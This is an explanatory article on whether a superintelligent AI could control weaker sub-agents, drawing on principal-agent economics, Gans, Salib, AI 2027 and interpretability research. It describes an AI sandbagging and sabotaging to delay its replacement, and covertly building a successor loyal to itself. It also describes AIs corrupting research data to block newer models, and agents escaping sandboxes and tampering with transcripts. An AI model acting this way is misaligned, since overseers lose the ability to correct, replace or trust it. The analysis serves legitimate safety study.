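# Can a superintelligent AI safely govern agents weaker than itself?

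## What does it mean for a superintelligence to govern weaker agents?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The definition doesn't depend on what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious, but it excludes companies and the scientific community. These groups can do things that no single person can, but they do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

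A superintelligent AI might build other AI systems to work for it. Like people building AI now, it would have made something that acts by itself, and it would want some assurance about how that system will act. Whether it could get that assurance, at least for agents less able than itself, is a question in AI safety that also draws on economics, logic, the theory of computation and biology.

The designer is the agent that builds other agents and tries to govern them. A sub-agent is a less capable agent that the designer builds or directs. A successor is an agent the designer builds that is at least as capable as the designer. A rival is an agent with different goals that can take resources from the designer or block its plans. A rival need not be smarter than the designer, and a sub-agent can become a rival.

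In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) starts from Bostrom's best-known thought experiment. An AI that manages production in a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it ends by converting the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Suppose a superintelligence has the same job at a much earlier stage. It runs one plant and wants to run fifty. To expand, it wants 10,000 workers, each about as capable as a competent human, to drive, repair machines and negotiate with suppliers. It also wants one research agent, more capable than the workers but well short of the manager, to look for cheaper materials and better machinery. The manager is the designer, and the other 10,001 are its sub-agents. If the research agent turned out to be as capable as the manager, it would be a successor. If 300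 workers seized a warehouse for their own purposes and the manager could not get it back, they would be rivals, even though each of them is far less capable than the manager.

The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*). Many quotations of the passage omit this condition.

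In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one". He thought people could get round this by letting the machine improve itself, for instance by growing larger. In the same essay, the main machines also design "low-grade robots" for ordinary work, and Good mentions no reluctance to do so. He thought the robots' brains would probably be inside the main machines, which would communicate constantly with the robots' bodies. Robots of this kind are more like limbs than staff, so loyalty becomes a problem only when the designer lets its sub-agents make their own decisions.

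### Delegation and the control problem

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described agency as a contract by which one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, to do a job and leaves some of the decisions to the agent. A commentary on Bostrom from IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, gives the example of a busy house buyer who hires an agent to view houses and negotiate a price. The agent's aims differ from the buyer's, because he wants the fee and will never live in the house. He also knows things the buyer doesn't, so he can lie about how many houses he saw.

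Jensen and Meckling split this cost into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent may spend money on guarantees of good conduct, called bonding. The residual loss is the harm the principal still suffers because the agent decides differently from how the principal would have wished. For the factory manager, these would be the cost of inspecting the workers, the cost to the workers of proving themselves reliable, and the production still lost. Jensen and Meckling held that no one can generally bring the total to zero. They also noticed that the problem recurs at every level of an organisation. A chief executive who diverts some of the owners' money depends on vice presidents who can in turn divert some of it. A superintelligence that people have built, and that now builds its own staff, would be in the chief executive's position.

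Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give a numerical example in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. An employer cannot see whether a gold miner works hard or shirks. A good find brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500. The probability of a good find is 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 if he shirks. On a fixed wage he gains nothing from effort, so he shirks. The employer then pays the lowest possible wage, which is zero in this simplified model, and expects to earn 1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000. If the employer instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, the miner works hard and the employer expects to earn 2/3 × $1,900 + 1/3 × $500, or about $1,433. The employer still cannot see the miner's effort, but the contract works because it ties his pay to the value of the find, which the employer can see.

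Bostrom defines the control problem as the problem a project faces in ensuring that the superintelligence it is building "will not harm the project's interests". IEET's commentary explains how he distinguishes it from a more ordinary agency problem, between the sponsors of an AI project and the engineers they hire. Gans treats the control problem as a superintelligent version of the principal-agent problem, and doubts that economists' usual tools are good enough for it, since they are imperfect and leave some risk of very large harm. Bostrom's definition does not require a human principal, so the builder trying to control the agent may itself be a machine.

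Bonuses and other incentive pay do not influence AI agents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An AI's builder can instead choose the agent's goals. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes this the main contrast between human and artificial agents. Human agents have interests of their own, whereas an AI, in LaCroix's view, has only the values its makers program, and conflicts of aims arise because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Rauba and colleagues are less sure that the makers' specification is the only source of an AI's goals. They cite experiments in which language models pursued goals that nobody had given them.

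LaCroix points out that even an agent whose incentives exactly match the principal's may do something unwelcome if the two know different things. Rauba and colleagues find the same difference in knowledge between an AI supervisor and the AI agents it gives subtasks to. Each agent has read material that the supervisor has not, its internal computation is hard to interpret, and its account of its own reasoning may be selective or composed afterwards.

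Economics is more useful here when the principal is the more intelligent party. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Tom Davidson, reports that a long search, which included asking several contract theorists, found two papers with models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The literature therefore offers little guidance on people overseeing a superintelligence, where the capability gap (how far the overseer exceeds the overseen in ability) is negative. It applies rather better to a superintelligence overseeing less capable workers, since economists do study capable firms that deal with less capable individuals. However, the great majority of these models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. A superintelligence would come closer to that than a human employer does, but the models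 give no reason to think that even a superintelligence would know every action.

### What an agent wants and what it can do

IEET's commentary describes Bostrom's two groups of remedies for the control problem. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals with the aim of alignment, the match between what an agent pursues and what its maker wants it to pursue. Capability control, which is control in the narrower sense, limits what the AI can do. For example, its makers might cut it off from the outside world, run it on slow hardware, or set tripwires that end the project if it shows a forbidden ability.

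Shared goals and restraints can each exist without the other. A worker who wants exactly what the factory manager wants does little harm with a master key, and one who would love to sell off the steel does no harm as long as they can't open the gate. These two workers may look alike from outside for years. If 10,000 workers behave well behind locked gates, the manager has learned that the gates hold, but perhaps not much about the workers.

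Making an agent weak is one way to control it. Bostrom calls this stunting, and he warns that an AI stunted too little may overcome its handicaps, while one stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software. He was writing about humans stunting an AI, but a superintelligence would have to strike the same balance with the weaker agents it governs.

### Three ways to be weaker

An agent can be weaker than its designer in the sense that it has less power to seize resources. Gans models this with the "jungle" devised by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. Strength in this model is separate from intelligence. Gans gives a newly activated AI a strength of zero, however intelligent it is, because it has no means yet of taking things from others.

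An agent can also be weaker than its designer because it has less general intelligence, so it learns, plans and reasons worse at all kinds of tasks. Or it can have a narrower range of tasks, like a chess program that beats every human player but can only play chess.

People easily confuse these meanings because they tend to go together in human life, but an agent can be weak in one sense and strong in another. Suppose the factory has a small program that controls the electricity supply. It handles only loads, temperatures and switches, and a child could outwit it. But it can cut the current to the whole site, including the computers on which the manager runs. This program is about as weak as an agent can be in intelligence and range, yet it has more power than anyone else in the building. It can do damage without plotting to. If its goal is to keep the transformers cool and nobody added an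 exception, it may switch off the manager on a hot afternoon.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that anyone who holds delegated power can use it for purposes beyond those allowed. An agent permitted to cut the power for repairs can also cut it for sabotage or by mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats an agent's authority as a set of permissions: which data it may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. A principal can widen or narrow each permission regardless of how intelligent the agent is. Wider permission to act reduces monitoring, because the principal reviews less, but raises the residual loss, because more actions can go wrong.

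By contrast, a superintelligence in a sealed room with no connection to anything has great intelligence and range but, for the moment, no power. An agent with a narrow range can also be more able than the manager within that range. For example, an agent that only breaks into computer systems might do so better than the manager, since a superintelligence by definition excels at *nearly* all intellectual work. Gans similarly assumes that an AI improves fastest by employing specialists.

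### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

Many accounts of AI takeover have one AI multiply its reach through agents that it builds. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a fictional AI company turns into a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of sidelined human managers. One of the systems, Agent-4, quietly subverts oversight (the checking of what an agent does in time to correct it) while it prepares to shape the next system, Agent-5. The scenario is, as its writers put it, one of many possible futures, and Agent-5 is a successor, the harder case for a designer. Still, a superintelligence that could trust nothing it built would have to do everything itself. It would probably grow more slowly, and people would have more time to stop it. If it could rely on 10,000 workers, that protection would be gone. (Anyone who hopes that a well-behaved superintelligence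 will one day keep other AIs in order must of course hope that it *can* govern them.)

The argument for restraint is that a superintelligence would face the same problem controlling the agents it builds as people face controlling it, and so should be deterred from building them. Gans gives an economic version of this argument. One reply is that the superintelligence could build only agents weaker than itself, which it can control. The objection to this reply is that any sufficiently capable subordinate could build a rival.

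These arguments can address different questions, because "weaker" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Gans's version concerns power, since his AI fears an offspring that can take its resources, however intelligent that offspring is. In the reply, "weaker" usually means less intelligent, and in that sense the electricity program could keep its key. According to the counter-reply, a subordinate that starts out with less of both can make up the difference in power if it is intelligent enough and applies that intelligence to building things. That risk is greater for the manager's research agent than for its workers. The manager could make the workers rather dull and still get most of the work out of them, but the research agent has to be clever enough to design things.

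## Would the control problem deter an AI from building other agents?

Gans first circulated his model in 2017 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026. In it, someone switches on a superintelligent AI whose only goal is paperclips, and people have no way to control it. Gans concludes that, under certain assumptions, the AI would not take over the world, because to do so it would have to build another AI that it could not control either.

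### The jungle

In Gans's jungle model, the strong take resources from the weak, whereas people in most economic models trade. Gans ranks all humans by strength, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and gives each some resources. He assumes that a stronger agent loses nothing by taking from a weaker one, and he leaves out coalitions. An AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources therefore ends up with everything.

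A paperclip AI may not always be able to use more resources. With today's technology, it needs certain metals and some machinery, and it can't use anything else. To use more of the world, it first has to learn to make paperclips out of other things. In Gans's model, the AI puts resources into this research until the last unit used yields just one more unit of usable material.

The AI starts with a strength of zero, so it also has to become stronger. Reaching strength *y* costs it *c*(*y*), and each additional unit of strength costs at least as much as the one before. It then collects *F*(*y*), everything held by people whose strength is below *y*. It chooses the *y* that maximizes *F*(*y*) − *c*(*y*).

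For example, suppose that everyone holds the same amount and that the world's resources add up to 1, so that *F*(*y*) = *y*. If strength costs *c*(*y*) = *y*²/4, the AI does best to reach *y* = 1. It takes everything and has three quarters left after paying for its strength. If strength costs four times as much, *c*(*y*) = *y*², the AI does best to stop at *y* = ½. It then has a quarter left, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property. Gans shows that the AI takes everything if each increase in strength, up to the maximum, brings in more than it costs. Along the way, the AI must also take enough from the weak to afford the strength it needs against the strong. The first step has to cost nothing, and Gans notes that philosophers usually assume the AI takes it by persuading people or trading with them.

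So far the AI has improved itself without help. Gans now assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. He defends both assumptions by appealing to the division of labour.

He then defines a control problem. Suppose that an agent of some given strength, the maker, switches on an AI. The maker has a control problem if three conditions hold:

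1. The maker and the AI have different interests.
2. The AI wants more resources than the maker, and everyone no stronger than the maker, hold between them.
3. The AI is stronger than the maker.

If all three are true, the maker loses everything it has. Gans's main result comes from putting the paperclip AI in the maker's position. The paperclip AI has no strength, so a power-seeking AI that it built would be stronger than it as soon as it gained any power. The power-seeker wants power for its own sake and would spend all its resources on getting more, so a rule that it must hand over whatever it doesn't spend would yield nothing. The paperclip AI can expect no paperclips if it switches on the power-seeker and some if it doesn't, so it leaves the power-seeker off. It stays weak and has to buy its steel like anyone else, and its existence leaves people no worse off.

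The third condition fails for an agent that is weaker than its maker and stays weaker. If the factory manager of the previous section has more power than its drivers, they can't take its resources, however much their aims differ from its own. In Gans's sense, the manager has no control problem with them. (Gans even lets the paperclip AI switch on research AIs, because these do not accumulate power.) His newly activated AI starts with zero strength, so no agent can be weaker than it. But a manager that already owns fifty plants and commands their security systems can have agents much weaker than itself. Gans extends his result to makers of any strength, but only for a power-seeker that would keep accumulating power until it had overtaken everyone. His argument gives the manager a reason not to build that agent, but no reason not to hire 10,000 drivers.

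### Copying the goal, or doing without a second agent

The power-seeker in Gans's proof wants only power, which seems a strange goal for a paperclip AI to give it. The paperclip AI might instead tell it to gather resources and hand them over. People can't do the same with their own AIs because they don't know how to write human values as code, but a paperclip AI's goal might already be code that it could copy into the power-seeker.

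Gans replies that the trouble would start once the power-seeker had finished its job. It would then have no further purpose and ought to switch itself off for good. But if it thinks there is any chance that its maker will need it again, it will stay on. If it thinks there is any chance of needing more power, it will keep accumulating it, using resources that could have become paperclips. Its interests diverge from its maker's because it is uncertain and can't undo being switched off, and this happens while it is the stronger of the two.

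This reply shows that some conflict would remain, but Gans's proof holds only if the paperclip AI ends up with nothing. An agent that really wants to supply its maker, but keeps too large a reserve out of caution, wastes some resources, much like an overfunded security department. The maker may still be far better off than it would be without the agent. Economists would count the waste as residual loss, which people accept whenever they hire anyone.

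The AI could also avoid the control problem by improving itself without building a separate agent, and Gans grants that his result would then fail. He sees an AI that reprograms itself as becoming a different entity, and he leaves open whether the old one could commit the new one to its goals. If it could, a takeover would again be possible. In a less technical blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, he suggests that an AI developing "Terminator capabilities" in itself might fear changing its own goals without noticing.

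This fear has some mathematical support. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses imperfect agents that can rewrite themselves. An agent that only lacks knowledge does not later become misaligned as a result. But if an agent optimises imperfectly, meaning that it doesn't always pick the best action by its own standards, its alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. For instance, if each round of changes increased its deviation from the original goal by 10 per cent, fifty rounds would multiply that deviation more than a hundredfold. A superintelligence would optimise better than any human, but the definition doesn't require it to be perfect. Even so, the danger might not deter it, because an agent that picks its modifications badly may also be bad at predicting their effects.

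### A gamble on loyalty

Gans's proof contains no probabilities. In it, the power-seeker is certain to ruin its maker, so the maker has no odds to weigh. In the blog post, he writes that the paperclip AI must be "100 percent certain" of overcoming the control problem before it will take the risk. That requirement is much too strict for some goals.

Suppose the AI's utility is linear in paperclips, so each additional clip is worth as much to it as the last. It can stay in its factory and make a million clips for certain, or it can build a powerful agent that will probably betray it and leave it with no clips. There is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent will stay loyal and make 10³⁰ clips out of a good part of the universe. On average, building the agent yields 10⁻⁶ × 10³⁰ = 10²⁴ clips, 10¹⁸ times as many as staying in the factory. The AI should refuse to build the agent only if it puts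 the chance of loyalty below 10⁶/10³⁰, or 10⁻²⁴, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of failure.

The result depends heavily on how much the AI values additional clips. For example, an AI might value every tenfold increase equally, so that a million clips count as 6 and 10³⁰ clips as 30. If failure leaves it with a single clip, that outcome counts as 0. The safe choice is now worth 6 and the gamble 0.00003, and the AI would accept the gamble only if the chance of loyalty were at least one in five. An AI that wants exactly a million clips has even less to gain, although Bostrom warned that it might keep making or recounting clips forever to be more certain that it had reached its target.

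Even the linear AI can wait rather than gamble now. If a century of research would raise the chance of loyalty from one in a million to one in two, waiting would raise the average yield from 10²⁴ clips to 5 × 10²⁹, and nearly all of the universe would still be there. The AI will prefer to wait if it expects to survive that long, but it has little to lose by trying now if it expects its owners to replace it soon. It also can't leave the work to others. People who are unsure whether they have solved alignment can do so, since most people's values are roughly alike, but if this AI doesn't build a paperclip-making superintelligence, probably no one will.

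So the control problem deters an AI that is easily satisfied or has plenty of time, but does much less to deter one with a boundless goal and a short life expectancy.

### Why a copied objective may not be enough

Salib (2024), a law professor, reaches a conclusion close to Gans's from different assumptions in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Gans's was the only academic paper he knew of that had formally examined whether AIs would have an incentive to improve themselves. He objects that Gans lets an AI improve only by creating narrower AIs that specialise in power, and that Gans takes for granted that the AI can't solve alignment. Salib drops the first assumption and argues for a weaker version of the second, that aligning a more capable AI is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

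In his example, an AI called AI1 makes paperclips and is considering building a more capable one, AI2. Suppose AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training. That formula probably gave AI1 credit only for the clips it made itself, because an AI that got credit for every clip made anywhere would learn very little. AI2 then gets credit only for its own clips, so it has a strong reason to get rid of AI1, which is using up steel.

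AI1 could try to avoid this by tying both AIs to the same score, or by retraining itself until it becomes AI2. Salib thinks both approaches would fail too, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns in training to pursue something that only correlates with what its objective function rewards. His main example is human beings. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but people came to want food and sex, which used to correlate with fitness, and they kept wanting them even after Darwin explained why they did.

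He also describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI in a simulated world by rewarding it for each locked chest it opened. Each chest took one key, and in training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped it get more reward. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. It still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, because it had come to value keys at least as much as chests.

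AI1 may be in the same position. Perhaps it earned its rewards by bending metal into clips and now values the bending itself. AI2, trained on the same score, might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would do very well by the original score, but it would be using metal that AI1 wants to bend.

Salib gives three reasons to expect that highly capable agents will usually misgeneralise. First, many different goals would earn the same reward in training, so an AI is likely to hit on a wrong one first and then get better at pursuing it. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around. People, for example, choose breakfast without working out how it will affect the number of their descendants. Third, an AI that cares about the score itself may try to tamper with it, and developers discard AIs that they catch doing this.

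AI1 can't avoid the problem by copying its real goals instead of its objective function. It can find and read the objective function, but its learned goals are spread over billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To locate them, it would have to solve interpretability, the problem of reading a neural network's goals and reasoning from its internal workings, which people have not solved.

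None of this requires AI2 to be cleverer than AI1. A driver that the manager trains to deliver steel might end up caring about full trucks instead. Misgeneralisation is a reason to expect imperfect loyalty from any agent made by training, weak or strong. To conclude that an AI would fear such agents, Salib also assumes that danger grows with capability, which gives the AI less reason to fear weak agents.

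Salib's argument applies less well if AI1 makes exact copies of itself, since they would share its goals. Salib answers that if AI1 wants to bend metal *itself*, each copy will want to do its own bending and will compete with AI1. He adds that large groups often behave in ways their members never intended. But training need not produce such selfish goals. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the Agent-4 collective tries to preserve itself, but individual copies don't mind being shut down, because that happens to them all the time during research.

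AI1 could also leave its mind unchanged and run it on faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is fairly safe for the AI. He adds that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice, and that a mind running at enormous speed could develop new priorities.

AI1 might still find this a risk worth taking. It could also collect better information, or build narrow tools such as a program that only designs alloys. Either would make it more capable without retraining it, so Salib's argument is strongest for new or retrained models.

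### Which ability comes first

An AI might improve itself anyway if it failed to see the danger or had already learned to avoid it. Salib therefore asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: to improve itself, to recognize the risk of doing so, and to align the improved version with its current goals. He makes a first estimate of how dangerous each of the six possible orders would be to people.

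| | Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-improvement, risk apprehension, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| 2 | Self-improvement, alignment, risk apprehension | Improves at once to the limit | High |
| 3 | Risk apprehension, self-improvement, alignment | Pauses from the start | Low |
| 4 | Risk apprehension, alignment, self-improvement | Pauses from the start | Low |
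| 5 | Alignment, risk apprehension, self-improvement | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |
| 6 | Alignment, self-improvement, risk apprehension | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because he expects AIs to master easier problems before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI must know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it must know this and also be able to do frontier machine-learning research. Alignment looks harder still, since aligned AIs are rare among the possible capable AIs, and anyone searching for one will probably come across many misaligned ones on the way. Human abilities suggest the same order. Almost anyone can follow the plot of a *Terminator* film, a small number can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved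 alignment.

He also argues that most of the dangerous orders would be likely only in a world that was safer for other reasons. If alignment were easier than improving AI, as orders 4, 5 and 6 require, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. If alignment came before any awareness of risk, as in orders 2, 5 and 6, it would have to happen without anyone aiming at it. Capable AIs might then converge on the same moral principles, which would be good news if those principles resembled human ones.

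The argument's weak point is the inference that an AI that recognizes a risk will decline to take it. The linear paperclip AI understands the risk and gambles anyway, and Salib acknowledges that people do the same.

Salib predicts from the third order that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human level, because they will refuse to go further until they have solved alignment. Progress had not levelled off by the end of 2026, and models had become much better at machine-learning research than GPT-4, the model Salib discussed. But he qualified the prediction with "at least if AIs have their way", and so far they haven't. People decide which models to train, and the models that help with the work do so on instruction. Salib sets aside tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger but not self-improvement in his sense. Continued progress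 therefore doesn't refute him, but it makes the prediction less useful, because human developers may never let AIs have their way. A fairer test would look for reluctance. Researchers could ask a capable model to help build a successor with different goals, and check whether it worked less well than on equally hard tasks that didn't threaten its goals.

### Could AIs agree to hold back?

An AI's decision not to build other agents achieves little if another AI builds them. Companies that fear AI build it anyway, partly because they expect their competitors to. Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than companies do. They could show each other their code, so that each could check the others' intentions. An AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could predict the copy's choice from its own. Few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first, and there may be only one, which would not need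 to coordinate with any others.

AIs might even stop people from building better AI. Salib imagines them corrupting research data, planting bugs, damaging hardware and producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. They might do this because a more capable AI could be dangerous to them, and because its arrival could lead people to shut down the older models.

A pact of this kind fails if any member breaks it. If twenty AIs each have a 95 per cent chance of holding back, and they decide independently, there is only about a 36 per cent chance that all of them will. Copies of the same AI would be more likely to all hold back, because they would tend to decide alike, but they would also tend to make the same mistake.

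A more serious difficulty is that showing each other their code helps the AIs only if they can understand it, which Salib concedes in a note may be a hard interpretability problem. Much the same problem is supposed to stop AI1 from passing on its real goals. AIs that could read one another's intentions well enough to trust a pact would have solved much of the problem of building successors they could trust, so they would have less need of the pact.

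### Agent-4 builds a successor

Agent-4, the misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, faces the choice that Salib describes and goes ahead with building a successor. It deliberately underperforms on research that would lead to its own replacement, while working towards a successor loyal to it instead of to the company's written rules. When the company's researchers grow suspicious, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

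In the scenario's "race" ending, Agent-4 begins with no better understanding of AI goals than people have. Its own goals are a tangle of drives, and it can't say which are the real ones. It puts off the question by giving its successor, Agent-5, the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 can then work out what it wants later, under Agent-5's protection. It also comes to understand its own cognition, and builds Agent-5 by rewriting much of its own tangled circuitry as long but readable code. Agent-4 therefore solves interpretability, the problem on which Salib expects AIs to get stuck.

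Agent-4 has 300,000 copies of itself to work on the task, each thinking at 60 times human speed. In a month they do as much thinking as one person would in 1.5 million years, but research speeds up by much less than this suggests because computing power for experiments is scarce. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 can also try designs that contain literal copies of itself, which people can't easily do with human minds. It can do most of the work openly, since research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks very much like research on making it obey the company.

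The scenario fits Salib's third order. Agent-4 sees the risk, can improve AI, and holds back until it has solved alignment. But its pause lasts about a month, whereas Salib expects a long one. According to a note in the scenario, though, aligning a successor might be difficult.

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the one-month timeline implausible, giving Agent-4 a 7.4 per cent chance of aligning Agent-5 sufficiently in that time and a 21.3 per cent chance of *believing* that it has. If Agent-4 doesn't believe it has succeeded, Gatlen sees a 58.2 per cent chance that it delays Agent-5 by three months or more through sandbagging or sabotage. Gatlen describes these figures as intuitions. Together they imply about a 46 per cent chance of such a delay, and at least a 14 per cent chance that Agent-4 builds Agent-5 in the false belief that it is safe. A competing lab's progress would eventually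 end any delay by forcing Agent-4 to go ahead with whatever alignment it had.

How long the pause lasts depends on how good the AI is at alignment research. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a forum post with an argument much like Salib's, makes an explicit exception for an AI that is misaligned with people and can solve alignment. A contributor to the forum thread *truepath's Shortform* thinks that dangerous AIs are likely to be of this kind, because the advantages that make them dangerous would also help them align other AIs with themselves. They would be better than people at solving problems and would effectively have more time.

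Salib agrees about superhuman AIs. He writes that if people built one directly, it would probably solve alignment before they did and then produce even more capable models that served its goals instead of human ones. His argument for restraint is therefore about AIs near human level, and it gives much less reason to expect restraint from a superintelligence.

Even if the control problem deters an AI from building stronger agents, it can still put weaker ones to work. Salib's argument concerns systems more capable than the AI itself, and Gans's concerns a system that would become more powerful than it. Neither argument gives Agent-4 a reason not to run a large staff of less capable, less powerful agents while it waits.

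## Why should a weaker agent be easier to control?

Gans's third condition for a control problem never holds for a designer that builds only weaker agents and keeps them weaker. Such a designer doesn't have to solve alignment first, or even know what its sub-agents want. If one of the factory manager's drivers would rather sell the steel than deliver it, the manager loses a truckload, finds the driver and replaces it. Shops treat theft similarly, as a cost they keep low but never expect to eliminate.

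This reply assumes that the manager can find the driver and replace it. To do so, the manager can use its intelligence, its computing power and its access to the workers, since it has their code and controls the machines they run on. People already have this kind of access to any AI they train, and usually plenty of computing power. A company can copy its model, look up every parameter and delete the model, however intelligent it is. If access and computing power were enough, people would have no control problem with a superintelligence. So the reply depends on how much intelligence adds, because only that part of the manager's advantage grows with the capability gap.

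### Running the agent in advance

Before the manager deploys a worker, it can put a copy of the worker in a simulated warehouse and watch what the copy does. It can repeat the test thousands of times with small changes, which no employer can do with a human applicant. The manager needs a copy of the worker and enough computers, but not much intelligence, because it can record what the copy does without understanding why.

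But the manager needs a large number of trials. If the copy steals in none of 10,000 independent trials, the manager can be 95 per cent confident that it steals less than about 3 times in 10,000. With 10,000 workers who each meet one such temptation a day, that still allows up to three thefts a day. The manager would need about 11 million trials without a theft to be equally confident that the workers average no more than one theft a year.

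Trials are also informative only if they resemble the job. The capability gap helps here because a more intelligent manager can think of more situations that might tempt a worker, and a less intelligent worker is less likely to notice that the warehouse is fake. A mathematical proof of good behaviour would be better than any number of trials, if the manager could find one.

### Reading its internals

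A manager with access to a neural network can see its parameters and its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input). Both must be interpreted before they mean anything, and the science of interpreting them is young.

Two of the leading research teams have lowered their ambitions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems on which it could measure progress. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

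Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only their text reveals less of it. Another is that models have misbehaved in notable ways, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has been more successful, and Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to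 be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method of translation. The researchers start with two copies of the model they want to read. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They train the pair together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, however, and the researchers checked these findings by other means.

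Other tools read out single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* for an improved "lens" that more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

People don't always use their access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had successfully tampered with parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that one group of investigators evaluated. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had read the model's internals.

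A superintelligence should be much better at interpretability than people are, and its intelligence may help most there. But this is a forecast, since nobody has solved interpretability yet. The translation method also shows that some interpretability doesn't require the reader to be more capable than the model it reads, because the translator begins as a copy of that model.

### Choosing its goals and scope

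The manager trains its workers, so it can try to give them the goals it wants. Salib's argument about misgeneralised goals is a reason to expect this to work only partly, for drivers as much as for successors. The manager has more control over how much it asks of each agent than over the agent's goals.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a model of advanced AI based on narrow scope. In this model, a service is a system that performs a particular kind of task with limited resources and in limited time. His main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superintelligent translator might know more chemistry, history and psychology than any human, but use that knowledge only to translate better. The services are "comprehensive" because together they can do any task, including developing new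 services. The collection therefore has general intelligence, although no single service needs to be a superintelligent agent with plans for the world.

Drexler's safeguards work even when nobody can read a service's internals. A service that has never received a piece of information can't pass it on, whatever code it uses to communicate. It may work out some of what it hasn't been told, but no system could infer a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Training a service to be fast and cheap also tends to remove abilities that its task doesn't require. An overseer can monitor which other services a system calls on. A system that organises food production would normally request information about cooking, but a request for instructions on making nerve poisons would be alarming. Independent services can also check one another's work for errors. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay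 by Drexler, compares this arrangement to human institutions, which divide planning, decisions and operations, and give each operating unit a defined scope and budget.

Under this model, the factory manager could use four services instead of a research agent. One would propose alloys, another would simulate them, a third would estimate the cost of the ore, and a fourth would check the results for mistakes. None of them would need information about what the factory makes.

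Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, thinks that such a system faces a dilemma, because a powerful service is hard to make safe and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent. Many tasks are hard to divide among services. To write his critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how several services could share that work. He also expects many tasks to require the same mental abilities, so that it would be more efficient to build those abilities into one system. Large language models have since provided some evidence for this, because a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, although companies also adapt such models to narrower jobs.

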